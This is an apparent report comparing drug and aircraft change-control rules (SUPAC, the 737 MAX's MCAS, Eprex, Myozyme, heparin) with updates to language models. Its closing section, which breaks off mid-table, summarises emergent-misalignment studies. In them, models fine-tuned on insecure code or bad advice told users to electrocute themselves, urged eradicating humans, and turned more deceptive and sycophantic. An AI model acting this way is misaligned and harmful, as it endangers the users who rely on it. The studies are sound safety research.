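The FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1995), the SUPAC guidance for ordinary tablets and capsules, uses numbers to define "minimal potential". It sorts changes into levels and lists the tests and type of filing for each level. The 2004 guidance replaced many of these filing categories but kept those for changes in a drug's composition.

Suppose a company makes a 400-milligram tablet that releases its drug immediately. Besides the active ingredient, it contains two fillers, lactose and microcrystalline cellulose, which add bulk. The company wants to replace 10 milligrams of lactose with cellulose, make larger batches, move production to another city and use a sturdier bottle.

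| Change | Condition or limit | Class | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactose falls by 2.5 percent of tablet weight and cellulose rises by 2.5 percent | Changes in inactive ingredients total no more than 5 percent | Annual report | Usual quality tests; one batch in long-term storage |
| Batches grow from 100,000 tablets to 1.5 million | More than ten times the original test batch requires more evidence | Annual report | Comparison of how the tablets dissolve; three months of accelerated aging for one batch |
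| Production moves to another city | The new factory has a satisfactory inspection for this type of operation | 30-day supplement | Comparison of how the tablets dissolve; three months of accelerated aging for up to three batches |
| The new bottle is the same type of plastic with thicker walls | It protects at least as well, and approved tablets have already used its materials | Annual report | Evidence that it protects as well |

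The batch-size entry has changed since 1995, when the FDA wanted a supplement for any increase beyond ten times the size of the original test batch. For drugs that are not proteins, the FDA later moved these increases to a lighter class, the annual report, but kept the additional testing.

If the four changes are related, the company files them together under the strictest class that applies to any of them, which here is the 30-day supplement. This rule is still in use, and Niles (2025) included it in slides for a generic-drug industry conference. Under the rule, three related changes that each belong in the annual report also belong there as a group, even though they might interact. The company would still have to assess their effects, and SUPAC advises companies to consult the FDA about making multiple changes at once or within a short time. But the rule does not move changes to a stricter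 class because they are combined. That would be a serious gap for AI models if OpenAI was right to suspect that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together made its April 2025 update go wrong.

#### Larger changes to the recipe

SUPAC adds up the changes in the inactive ingredients regardless of their direction. The swap in the example counts as 5 percent, because lactose falls by 2.5 percent of the tablet's weight and cellulose rises by the same amount. If the company swaps 16 milligrams, the total is 8 percent, which requires prior approval. For a drug that dissolves and passes through the intestinal wall easily, the company would have to show that 85 percent of it dissolves within 15 minutes. A 24-milligram swap totals 12 percent, above the next limit of 10 percent, and normally requires a study in people.

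These limits are stricter for some drugs. For the blood thinner warfarin, any change beyond the first set of limits calls for a human study, because the FDA lists it among the drugs with a narrow range between too low a dose and too high a dose. Such a change also calls for a human study if the drug neither dissolves well nor passes easily through the intestinal wall.

A company cannot avoid the limits by making several small changes, because SUPAC measures each one from the approved recipe, not from earlier adjustments. If the company makes the 10-milligram swap twice, it has to count the full 20 milligrams, or 10 percent, in the second filing. The FAA similarly adds up an airplane's weight increases, but it can restart the count from a later design that met newer standards.

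#### Comparing how tablets dissolve

For the new factory and the larger batches, the company has to show that the new tablets dissolve like the old ones. It tests at least 12 tablets, measuring the percentage dissolved at several times, and can then compare the two sets of results with a similarity factor called f2:

f2 = 50 × log10(100 / √(1 + D))

Here D is the average of the squared differences between the old and new percentages. If the results are identical, D is zero and f2 is 100. If they differ by 10 percentage points at every time point, f2 is just under 50. The FDA treats values between 50 and 100 as a sign that the profiles are similar.

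Suppose 40, 65, 85 and 92 percent of the old tablet has dissolved after 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes, compared with 35, 58, 80 and 90 percent of the new one. The differences are 5, 7, 5 and 2 points, so D is (25 + 49 + 25 + 4) / 4 = 25.75. This gives an f2 of about 64, so the new tablet passes even though slightly less of it has dissolved at each measurement.

#### Comparing how people absorb them

A human bioequivalence study compares how quickly and how completely people absorb the two versions. In the design SUPAC outlines, each volunteer takes a single dose of one version, then a dose of the other once the first has had time to leave the body. Half the volunteers start with the new version. Researchers take repeated blood samples and calculate the drug's highest concentration and the total exposure over time.

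For each measure, they then estimate the ratio of the new version's average to the old version's, with a 90 percent confidence interval to show the uncertainty. Under the usual standard, the entire interval must lie between 80 and 125 percent. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, because if the new version delivers 80 percent as much as the old, the old delivers 125 percent as much as the new.

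Because the whole interval must fit, the standard is stricter than its limits may suggest. Three invented results show how it works:

| Estimated ratio | 90 percent confidence interval | Does the study detect a difference? | Are the versions bioequivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 88% to 98% | Yes | Yes |
| 93% | 78% to 111% | No | No |
| 100% | 92% to 109% | No | Yes |

In the first result, the new version almost certainly delivers slightly less of the drug, but the difference is small enough to accept. The second study found no clear difference only because it was too imprecise. A company could pass an ordinary test for a difference by running a small or careless study, but to pass this equivalence test it must show that any difference is small. Statistics cannot determine the width of the margin, which is a medical judgment about how much variation patients can tolerate.

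The FDA has recently reduced the number of studies it asks for. In October 2024 it published M13A, an international guideline on bioequivalence studies for immediate-release oral drugs. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Generic Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, it then revised its recommendations for hundreds of products. If food is unlikely to affect whether two versions are equivalent, generic-drug applicants now need one study, with volunteers either fasting or fed, instead of one of each kind.

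### Agreeing on the tests in advance

A company may be able to get a lighter class for a change by agreeing with the FDA beforehand on how to judge it. Under 21 CFR 314.70(e), the company submits a comparability protocol that specifies the type of change, the tests it will run and the results that will count as acceptable. The FDA must approve the protocol before the company uses it, and the change must then meet the protocol's conditions.

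This partly meets the request of the companies that wanted a decision tree, and the FDA suggested that they submit their trees as comparability protocols. Good test results can now help lower a change's class because the agency has already decided which tests are sufficient. The company also cannot choose its limits after seeing the data.

Suppose the tablet maker expects to add several factories over the next few years. Its protocol might require three batches from each factory, an f2 of at least 50 and no new impurity above a stated level. If the FDA agrees, the company could use a lighter reporting class, but only for factories that pass. The arrangement works best for changes the company can foresee and whose effects it can measure. The FDA now accepts similar plans, called predetermined change control plans, for medical devices that use AI.

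Established conditions, the legally binding parts of an application, also reduce the number of filings. They determine which changes a company must report, whereas a comparability protocol covers a change it expects to make. Under the international guideline Q12, the company proposes which details of its process should be binding and how it will report changes to each one. If its experiments show that mixing the powder for 5 to 40 minutes makes no difference to the tablets, it could ask the FDA not to treat the exact mixing time as binding. If the FDA agreed, the company could adjust the time within that range under its own quality system.

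### How many changes the FDA reviews

The FDA receives thousands of manufacturing supplements a year. The figures below are for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and come from the generic-drug report and the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, which covers brand-name drugs and most biological products. In each case the agency aims to meet its deadline for 90 percent of filings.

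| Filing | Received in fiscal 2025 | Review goal | On time in fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name and biological: prior approval required | 1,667 | 4 months | 97% |
| Brand-name and biological: prior approval not required | 1,787 | 6 months | 98% |
| Generic: standard prior approval supplement | 1,712 | 6 or 10 months | 98% |
| Generic: priority prior approval supplement | 122 | 4, 8 or 10 months | 98% |

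For brand-name and biological products, the number of manufacturing changes that had to wait for approval was 33 percent above its average for the previous five years, while the number that did not have to wait was only 5 percent above its average.

Generic-drug makers use the lighter classes more. Lachman Consultants' *Full FY 2025 OGD Statistical Report Issues* (2025) counts 11,715 generic supplements in fiscal 2025, nearly the same as the year before. Of the 932 that arrived in September, 787, or 84 percent, were in the two classes that let a company start distributing before approval. The totals include more than manufacturing changes, so they are not directly comparable with the brand-name figures. They also leave out changes that companies described only in annual reports, so the true number of changes is higher.

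These deadlines would be long for a language model. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o received a major update roughly every ten weeks in its first year. If each update had needed prior approval and the review had taken the full four months, OpenAI would have had the next one ready before the FDA finished reviewing the last. A 30-day notice would have fitted between updates, but in that time the agency mostly checks the change's classification and the paperwork.

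The FDA has repeatedly moved changes into lighter classes to keep the workload manageable. It expected the 2004 rule to shift about 1,283 manufacturing changes from supplements to annual reports. Ten years later, the number of supplements was still rising, and the agency listed more types of change that companies could put in the annual report (Outsourcing-Pharma, *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes*, 2014). Such figures measure how much reviewing the FDA avoided, but judging whether it moved the right changes would also require knowing how often they later caused defects.

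In March 2026, the FDA asked for comments on whether to revise SUPAC (*Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry*, 2026). Most of the guidance dates from 1995 to 1997, and the FDA acknowledged that newer documents, including Q12, may supersede or conflict with parts of it. It asked companies whether they could readily identify a change's class from the guidance, and whether it should merge the separate documents. The FDA still considers the basic approach relevant.

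The European Union has also been revising its scheme, which sorts changes into three types. Companies can make Type IA changes before notifying the regulator, must notify it before making Type IB changes, and need its approval before making Type II changes. An amended regulation took effect in January 2025, and new guidelines on classifying changes followed in January 2026.

### Products that are hard to describe

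SUPAC's numerical limits suit tablets because chemists can specify what a tablet contains. Biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies, are harder to describe. An aspirin molecule has 21 atoms, while an antibody has roughly 20,000. Living cells assemble the antibody and attach sugars to it in patterns that vary with temperature, nutrients and other conditions, so every batch is a mixture of slightly different molecules. No set of tests identifies all of them. Manufacturers therefore describe the product partly by how they make it.

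A separate rule, 21 CFR 601.12 (*Changes to an approved application* in the eCFR), covers licensed biological products. It has the same four classes as the drug rule but is stricter in several ways. The drug rule requires a company to assess a change's effects, while this one requires it to demonstrate through suitable studies that the change does no harm. A company always needs prior approval to change the cell line or establish a new master cell bank, the frozen stock from which it grows its production cells. It must also report changes in certain responsible personnel. If a company repeatedly breaks the rule, the FDA can require prior approval for every change.

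Regulators do not treat every process change as creating a new product that needs its own clinical trials, as they would if the process literally defined the product. An international guideline from 2004, Q5E, lets a manufacturer compare the product from before and after a change, starting with laboratory tests of its structure, purity and biological activity. The two versions need not be identical, but they must be highly similar, and the manufacturer must know enough about any differences to predict that they will not make the product less safe or effective. If laboratory tests are not enough to show this, the manufacturer may need to run studies in animals or people.

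The reliability of such comparisons depends on the company's instruments. In December 2024, for example, the FDA approved a generic version of Victoza, a diabetes drug. Its active ingredient, liraglutide, is a small protein-like molecule whose copies can cluster together. FDA scientists developed more sensitive ways to measure these clusters using nuclear magnetic resonance, which can reveal changes that traditional methods might miss. Missing those changes could make two versions look more alike than they are.

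Language models resemble biological products more than tablets, because a developer can describe how it trained a model but cannot list everything the model will do. It therefore has to judge a new version by comparing samples of its behavior with the old version's, and this comparison reveals only the differences that the tests can detect. Laboratory tests found a difference when the maker of Myozyme, an enzyme for a rare muscle disease, began producing it in larger vessels. But routine tests missed a contaminant in the blood thinner heparin, and a change to the anemia drug Eprex had effects that its maker did not foresee.

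## Case reports of changes whose effects were misjudged

The argument that change classes do not suit AI models relies on the assumption that engineers and chemists can usually predict the effects of a change to an aircraft or drug from a description of the change. The cases of Eprex, Myozyme, heparin and a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX test that assumption.

### How MCAS grew during development

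The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than its predecessor's, and because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. In some conditions, the nose therefore tended to rise, which could bring the airplane closer to a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this tendency. MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

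At first, MCAS could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed, and only when both the force of a maneuver and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) were unusually high. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the airplane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, and allowed it to act without a hard maneuver.

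The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed the sequence largely from Boeing's documents in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" |
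| June 2013 | Boeing employees plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system |
| December 2015 | A Boeing engineer asks whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could make MCAS misbehave |
| March 30, 2016 | Program leaders approve the expanded MCAS; about three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asks the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
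| December 2016 to January 2017 | The FAA hands approval of two safety analyses that cover MCAS to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the airplane |

MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. In October 2018, a faulty reading on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the airplane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019, killing 157.

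Much of the danger was visible in the design. An earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing built for an Air Force tanker, used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and disengaged when the pilot pulled back on the controls. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 had identified the weakness that contributed to both crashes.

The pilots' reactions were harder to predict. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so by then it would have moved only about 1.1 degrees. A pilot who took ten seconds, as the test pilot had, would face the full 2.5 degrees, which MCAS reached in a little over nine seconds.

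The team found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure. The guidance was written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. Boeing had a measurement that contradicted the assumption in at least one case but did not report it to the FAA, and no specific rule required Boeing to do so.

Boeing also relied on a favorable calculation. Its safety analysis treated an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", a category in which the probability must be no more than one in ten million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the airplane would be flying in certain conditions at the time. The system itself therefore needed to fail no more rarely than once in ten thousand:

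1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests, and that using it here was not standard practice. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing did not repeat its assessments of single and multiple failures, although the software could now do much more.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing had reasons to make MCAS sound familiar, though it did not hide that the function existed. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training, and the Boeing employees who met in 2013 worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and more training. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA approved their plan to describe it as part of the speed trim system. That description was technically accurate, but it drew attention away from a use of the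 stabilizer that was new on a commercial airplane.

Boeing told the House Committee that it had informed the FAA of the expansion to low speeds many times, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information had reached disconnected groups within the FAA in fragments. Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion. Both accounts can be true, because an FAA pilot may see the software work on a test flight while the engineer responsible for the safety analysis reads an old description of it.

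The FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual did not know about the redesign that Boeing had approved that morning. The House Committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot who requested the removal knew about it. The committee quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general as saying that the FAA did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS until after the first crash.

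The agency had few people to look for such a gap. The FAA office overseeing Boeing's delegated organization had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while the organization itself had about 1,500. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the airplane's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Congress had wanted more delegation, as Elias noted in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021).

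The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have opened a formal inquiry into the new use of the stabilizer. The inquiry would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. This judgment was made in hindsight, but it suggests that an accurate and complete description would have exposed the central hazard. The first failure was therefore in disclosure, and untested assumptions about pilots then made the consequences worse.

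### How the changed product rule applied to the MAX

Boeing listed 201 differences between the 737 MAX and the previous model, and in July 2012 the FAA classified the MAX as a significant change. By default, the MAX therefore had to meet the standards in force in January 2012, when Boeing applied. Substantial changes require a new certificate, but the FAA did not consider these changes substantial, so Boeing could amend the existing one.

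MCAS, the software that could push the plane's nose down, was hard to find in this classification. The *Official Report* (2020) of the Transportation Department's Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process reproduces the 12 changes that Boeing identified as significant. They include new engines, a longer nose landing gear and a reshaped tail cone. MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions", a less specific entry than the one for the tail cone.

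The class was strict enough to bring in a newer rule on whether crews can safely use cockpit equipment. But Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to that rule, so nobody assessed whether it complied. Nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it either. A strict class has little effect if the applicant does not recognize which parts of the product it should cover.

The angle-of-attack sensors exposed another gap. Boeing had not changed them, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so they were outside "the change and areas affected by the change". Unlike the wing box in the FAA's winglet example, they carried no new load. But MCAS used their readings to control the stabilizer, so a wrong reading could now move it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also consider areas *affecting* a change.

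#### The exception for crew alerts

Boeing also obtained an exception from part of the current standard for cockpit alerts. Since 1982, most newly certified airliners have had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, but the 737 did not have one. In June 2012, a Boeing employee warned colleagues that many of the MAX's alerts were new or revised, so the airplane would have to meet the latest standard, which the existing alerting method could not satisfy.

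In the presentation, the employee proposed arguing that compliance was impractical because its cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and asked the finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story". Installing the new system would also have required more pilot training and made the MAX less like the 737s that airlines already flew. The FAA accepted the cost argument, so the MAX did not have to meet requirements that alerts reach pilots through at least two senses and that the system suppress inappropriate or unnecessary alerts.

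On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor triggered MCAS, made the control column shake, and produced wrong airspeed and altitude readings. According to the House Committee, some experts think a modern alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion, though nobody can show that it would have saved either airplane. The decision about that system took its cost into account, but it was made without knowledge that Boeing would later expand MCAS, which made confusing alerts much more dangerous. Boeing made that change two years after the FAA had set the certification basis.

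### Two inquiries, two views of the amended certificate

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not work well for cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human performance. Boeing's submissions had mostly shown compliance one change and one regulation at a time. The team wanted the FAA to presume instead that a change affects the whole aircraft until the applicant shows otherwise.

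The team distinguished complicated systems, where effects are proportionate to causes, from complex ones, where a small cause can have a very large effect. It said that an aircraft alone might be merely complicated, but an aircraft with its crew is complex. Methods for tracing a load through a wing may therefore fail to predict what happens when software, a false reading and a startled pilot interact.

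The Special Committee judged amended certificates more favorably. It asked a wide range of aviation experts whether a new type certificate would have brought more rigorous scrutiny or a safer airplane, and reported that they consistently said no. A new certificate would have required Boeing to certify the unchanged parts again, but the FAA would have used the same structured process. The committee also argued that amended certificates improve safety because they let manufacturers add modern features to designs with a long service record.

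These answers deserve some caution. The Special Committee described its approach as collaborative rather than investigatory, and it interviewed many people from the FAA, Boeing and the rest of the industry whose work it was reviewing. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX, quoted by the House Committee, called the conclusion "utterly incorrect", partly because a new certificate would have required modern crew alerts. But he was one critic, and the experts had a point about MCAS. Because it was new, it was open to review under either kind of certificate, and the same four-second assumption might have passed under both.

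The inquiries agreed more closely on the remedy. The Special Committee also wanted more attention to how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft, and to how many changes together affect the crew. It warned that assumptions made for an older version may not hold after the design has been adapted several times.

### Section 117

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 117 directed the FAA to reexamine the assumptions behind amended certificates and revise the process. The agency had to ensure that applicants evaluate changes at the level of the whole aircraft, define the key terms of the changed product rule, and develop objective criteria for substantial and significant changes. It also had to hold aircraft-level reviews during certification and keep records of relevant agreements with applicants.

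The section also told the FAA to decide how far certain features should rule out an amended certificate:

- a new or revised flight control system;
- a physical change that alters the aircraft's stability enough that it may need new software to handle acceptably;
- software that maintains stability in conditions where an earlier version did not need it;
- a change to how the structure carries loads, apart from lengthening or shortening the fuselage;
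- a novel feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The first three closely resemble the MAX. A list like this reduces the need to predict a change's effects, because it identifies kinds of change that deserve suspicion whatever the applicant expects them to do. But the list reflects the last accident, so it might omit other kinds of dangerous change. Congress also asked the FAA to consider an age limit after which nobody could amend a certificate.

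On April 15, 2024, more than three years after the Act, the FAA chartered the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to consider these requirements.

### Eprex: a reviewed change with a rare effect

Eprex is a manufactured form of erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells. People with kidney failure often need it because their kidneys produce too little of the hormone. Until 1998, the version that Johnson & Johnson sold outside the United States contained albumin, a protein from human blood, as a stabilizer. European regulators wanted companies to avoid such ingredients because they worried that these could transmit the human form of mad cow disease. Johnson & Johnson replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like additive already common in medicines, and glycine, an amino acid.

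Some patients then developed antibodies against the drug. The antibodies also blocked the patients' natural hormone, so their marrow almost stopped producing red cells, and many came to depend on transfusions. This condition, antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia, had been extremely rare in people taking this type of drug. A 2002 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described 13 cases, most of them in France.

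*Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy* (Bennett et al., 2004) counts 175 reported cases of pure red-cell aplasia among patients taking Eprex from January 1998 to April 2004, compared with 11 among patients taking NeoRecormon, a rival product, and 5 among those taking Epogen, which is sold in the United States. For 2001 to 2003, the estimated rates per 100,000 patient-years were 18 for Eprex without albumin, 6 for Eprex with albumin, 1 for NeoRecormon and 0.2 for Epogen.

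Even the highest of these rates is too low for an ordinary clinical trial to detect. At 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, researchers would have to follow about 16,600 patients for a year to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. A study comparing two formulations of an established drug typically has at most a few hundred patients. The old and new versions could therefore look equivalent in every feasible test before sale.

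Researchers proposed several explanations:

- **Clusters.** Polysorbate 80 can form tiny clusters called micelles. Some researchers suggested that hormone molecules attached to them in a repeating pattern, which the immune system might mistake for a virus.
- **Rubber.** Scientists at Johnson & Johnson suspected the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes. In their account, polysorbate 80 drew chemicals out of the rubber, and those chemicals strengthened the immune response to the drug.
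- **Handling.** Without albumin, the drug may have been less stable. If patients or pharmacies let it get too warm, its molecules could clump together, and clumped proteins are more likely to provoke antibodies.
- **Injection under the skin.** Nearly all the affected kidney patients had received the drug this way instead of into a vein. This probably increased the risk, but it cannot fully explain the rise, because patients also injected rival products under the skin.

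NeoRecormon contained a closely related additive, polysorbate 20, and had few cases, so a polysorbate alone was not enough to cause the problem. In 2005, the company's scientists, Boven and colleagues, published evidence for the rubber explanation and reported far fewer cases with coated stoppers. But around the time the company changed the stoppers, it also tightened its storage instructions, and European regulators told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of kidney patients. Bennett and colleagues found that the rate fell by 83 percent after the measures on storage, handling and injection. Because the changes came so close together, it is hard to say how much each one helped.

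The main published case for the rubber explanation appeared seven years after the new formulation, and other researchers continued to dispute the explanation. If the company's scientists were right, the new additive caused harm by interacting with a stopper that had not changed. The stopper, like the MAX's angle-of-attack sensor, would then be an old part that had taken on a new role.

The tests of the new Eprex formulation missed its effect, and better tests of the same kind would probably have missed it too. The classification was not at fault, because regulators knew about the new formulation and reviewed it, and the American drug rule also treats most such changes as major. Of the four cases, Eprex is the strongest evidence that a physical product, too, can change in ways that nobody can infer from an accurate description.

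### Myozyme: a difference the tests found

Myozyme treats Pompe disease, an inherited shortage of an enzyme that breaks down stored sugar in muscle. The FDA approved it in 2006, when Genzyme was making it in 160-liter vessels. These could not supply all the patients who needed the drug, so Genzyme also began using 2,000-liter vessels and wanted the FDA to treat their output as the same drug.

Laboratory comparisons showed that the production cells attached a different pattern of sugars to the enzyme at the larger scale. Muscle cells use some of these sugars to take in the enzyme. A description of the change would not have revealed the difference, because the cells and the intended enzyme were the same. In 2008 the FDA decided that it could not treat the two versions as one product, and required a separate license application with clinical evidence for the larger-scale version.

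The FDA approved that version in 2010 under another name, Lumizyme, at first only for patients aged eight and older who had the later-onset form of the disease and no enlargement of the heart. European regulators had accepted the larger scale under the original name. In 2014 the FDA reviewed new information, concluded that the two products were chemically and biochemically comparable after all, and extended Lumizyme to patients of all ages.

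This case is usually cited as an example of comparability testing working, and in one respect it did work. Before the FDA allowed the new version onto the American market, the tests revealed a difference that could not be inferred from the description "larger vessel". But nobody had shown that the difference harmed patients, and the FDA's later conclusion suggests that it probably did not matter much. The change in the sugars was easier to measure than to interpret. Caution also meant that, for years, American patients had a more restricted supply than patients elsewhere.

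So the classes and disclosure worked, and the tests detected a difference, but the difference was hard to interpret. Other sensitive comparisons will have the same problem unless someone can say in advance which differences are acceptable.

### Heparin: a change that nobody declared

Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals use it in dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and by 2007 much of the American supply began in small workshops in China. Pig disease there had made the raw material scarcer and more expensive. Someone in the supply chain appears to have diluted the heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a cheap substance found in animal cartilage.

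The standard laboratory test measured how strongly a sample prevented clotting. The contaminant also prevents clotting, so adulterated heparin could pass. Some patients who received it developed low blood pressure, nausea and shortness of breath, often within half an hour. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths after such reactions, but many of the patients were already seriously ill, and it is unclear from the reports how many deaths the contaminant caused.

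In January 2008, a children's hospital in Missouri reported a group of reactions among its dialysis patients, before any laboratory had found the problem. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom et al., 2008) identified 152 reactions in 113 patients from 13 states between mid-November 2007 and the end of January. Among the dialysis centers the study compared, all those that had reported reactions used Baxter heparin, but only about 4 percent of the others did.

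Baxter began recalling its heparin in January. By March, scientists had identified the contaminant with nuclear magnetic resonance and other methods that separate or distinguish molecules by their structure. The FDA told manufacturers to use such methods, and the official standard for heparin soon included them. The methods had existed for decades, but nobody had routinely used them to test heparin because an impurity that imitated the drug's main effect was unexpected.

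This was a silent change in a regulated industry. The duty to report changes did not help, because whoever altered the material had strong reason to hide it and Baxter apparently did not know. The FDA had not inspected the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter's active ingredient, partly because it had confused the plant with another of a similar name. No classification system could have handled this change, because the people responsible for classifying changes were never told about it.

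The first failure was therefore that the change was not disclosed, and the second was that the test measured too little. If a company had asked the FDA for permission to replace part of its heparin with a modified cartilage extract, the FDA would certainly have refused, so the problem was not one of prediction.

### What these cases leave uncounted

People investigate failures much more thoroughly than successes, so these cases are weak evidence of how often experts misjudge changes. The FAA approved 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which cover modifications to existing designs, from 2013 to 2017. The type certificate for the Airbus A320 family has had 43 amendments. Drug companies file thousands of manufacturing supplements a year. Most of these changes presumably did roughly what their makers expected.

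A good overall safety record does not fill the gap, because it can omit deaths on airplanes the FAA approved. To show that the system worked, the Special Committee cited a fall in air carrier deaths from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019. Both MAX crashes happened in fiscal 2019. Their 346 deaths would have produced a rate of roughly 35, given the committee's figure of about a billion American passengers a year. The statistic evidently excludes them because they happened on foreign airlines.

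Some misjudged changes also go unnoticed. Doctors recognized the Eprex cases because the condition was distinctive and had been almost unknown among patients taking such drugs. If the new formulation had caused a few more heart attacks among kidney patients, who already have many, doctors might have mistaken the increase for ordinary illness. Case reports therefore omit some misjudged changes as well as the changes that people judged correctly.

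Hindsight distorts the cases that become known. The House Committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and the 2015 question about a single sensor stands out in them because two airplanes later crashed. Engineers presumably ask similar questions about designs that turn out to be safe. Measuring how well such a question predicts an unsafe design would require counting those too.

The Eprex case is enough to disprove the claim that an accurate description of a physical change always reveals its effects. But the four cases can't show whether such surprises are rarer in aircraft and drugs than in language models. To measure that more fairly, researchers could take a random sample of changes, record what the maker and regulator expected of each, and follow the products for years. None of the inquiries into these cases did this.

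## Experiments on whether a model change reveals its effects

Experiments on language models can provide part of the comparison that the four case reports could not provide. Researchers can make the same change to several models, or make a harmless version of the change, and compare the results.

The claim that an update does not reveal its effects can mean three things, depending on what the person judging the update can examine.

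| What the reviewer has | Example | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| A plain description | "Further training on 6,000 programming examples" | The description does not show what else will change |
| The training data | The 6,000 examples | Even someone who studies the examples cannot tell |
| The changed weights | Complete copies of the old and new models | Even someone who inspects both models cannot tell without testing how they behave |

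If descriptions of an update are inadequate for classifying it, a regulator could demand the training data. If the data are inadequate too, nobody could classify the update reliably without examining or testing the new version after the company had trained it.

### Broad effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws. The models then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

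To measure misalignment, Betley and colleagues had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how benign it was) and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6 percent rate is probably the better guide to how common the problem was.

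The researchers also trained models on nearly the same insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. These models showed little of the broad misalignment. So "fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code" accurately describes both an update with serious side effects and one with few.

Later work has reproduced the main effect more consistently than this contrast. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one 32-billion-weight open model. When Nadaf repeated both kinds of training on a smaller open model, the copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples appeared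 to correct a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

Bad advice tends to have a stronger effect than insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 percent of the time on 168 questions about other subjects.

#### The same training in eight models

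Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They then tested for eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice, and left out any test question on the subject of the training. Because some behaviors were already common before training, they measured each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

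shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20 percent of tests before training and 60 percent afterward, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The table shows each model's average shift and the change in how many of its answers were coherent.

| Model | Size (billions of weights) | Average shift | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 14 | 0.565 | −23 |
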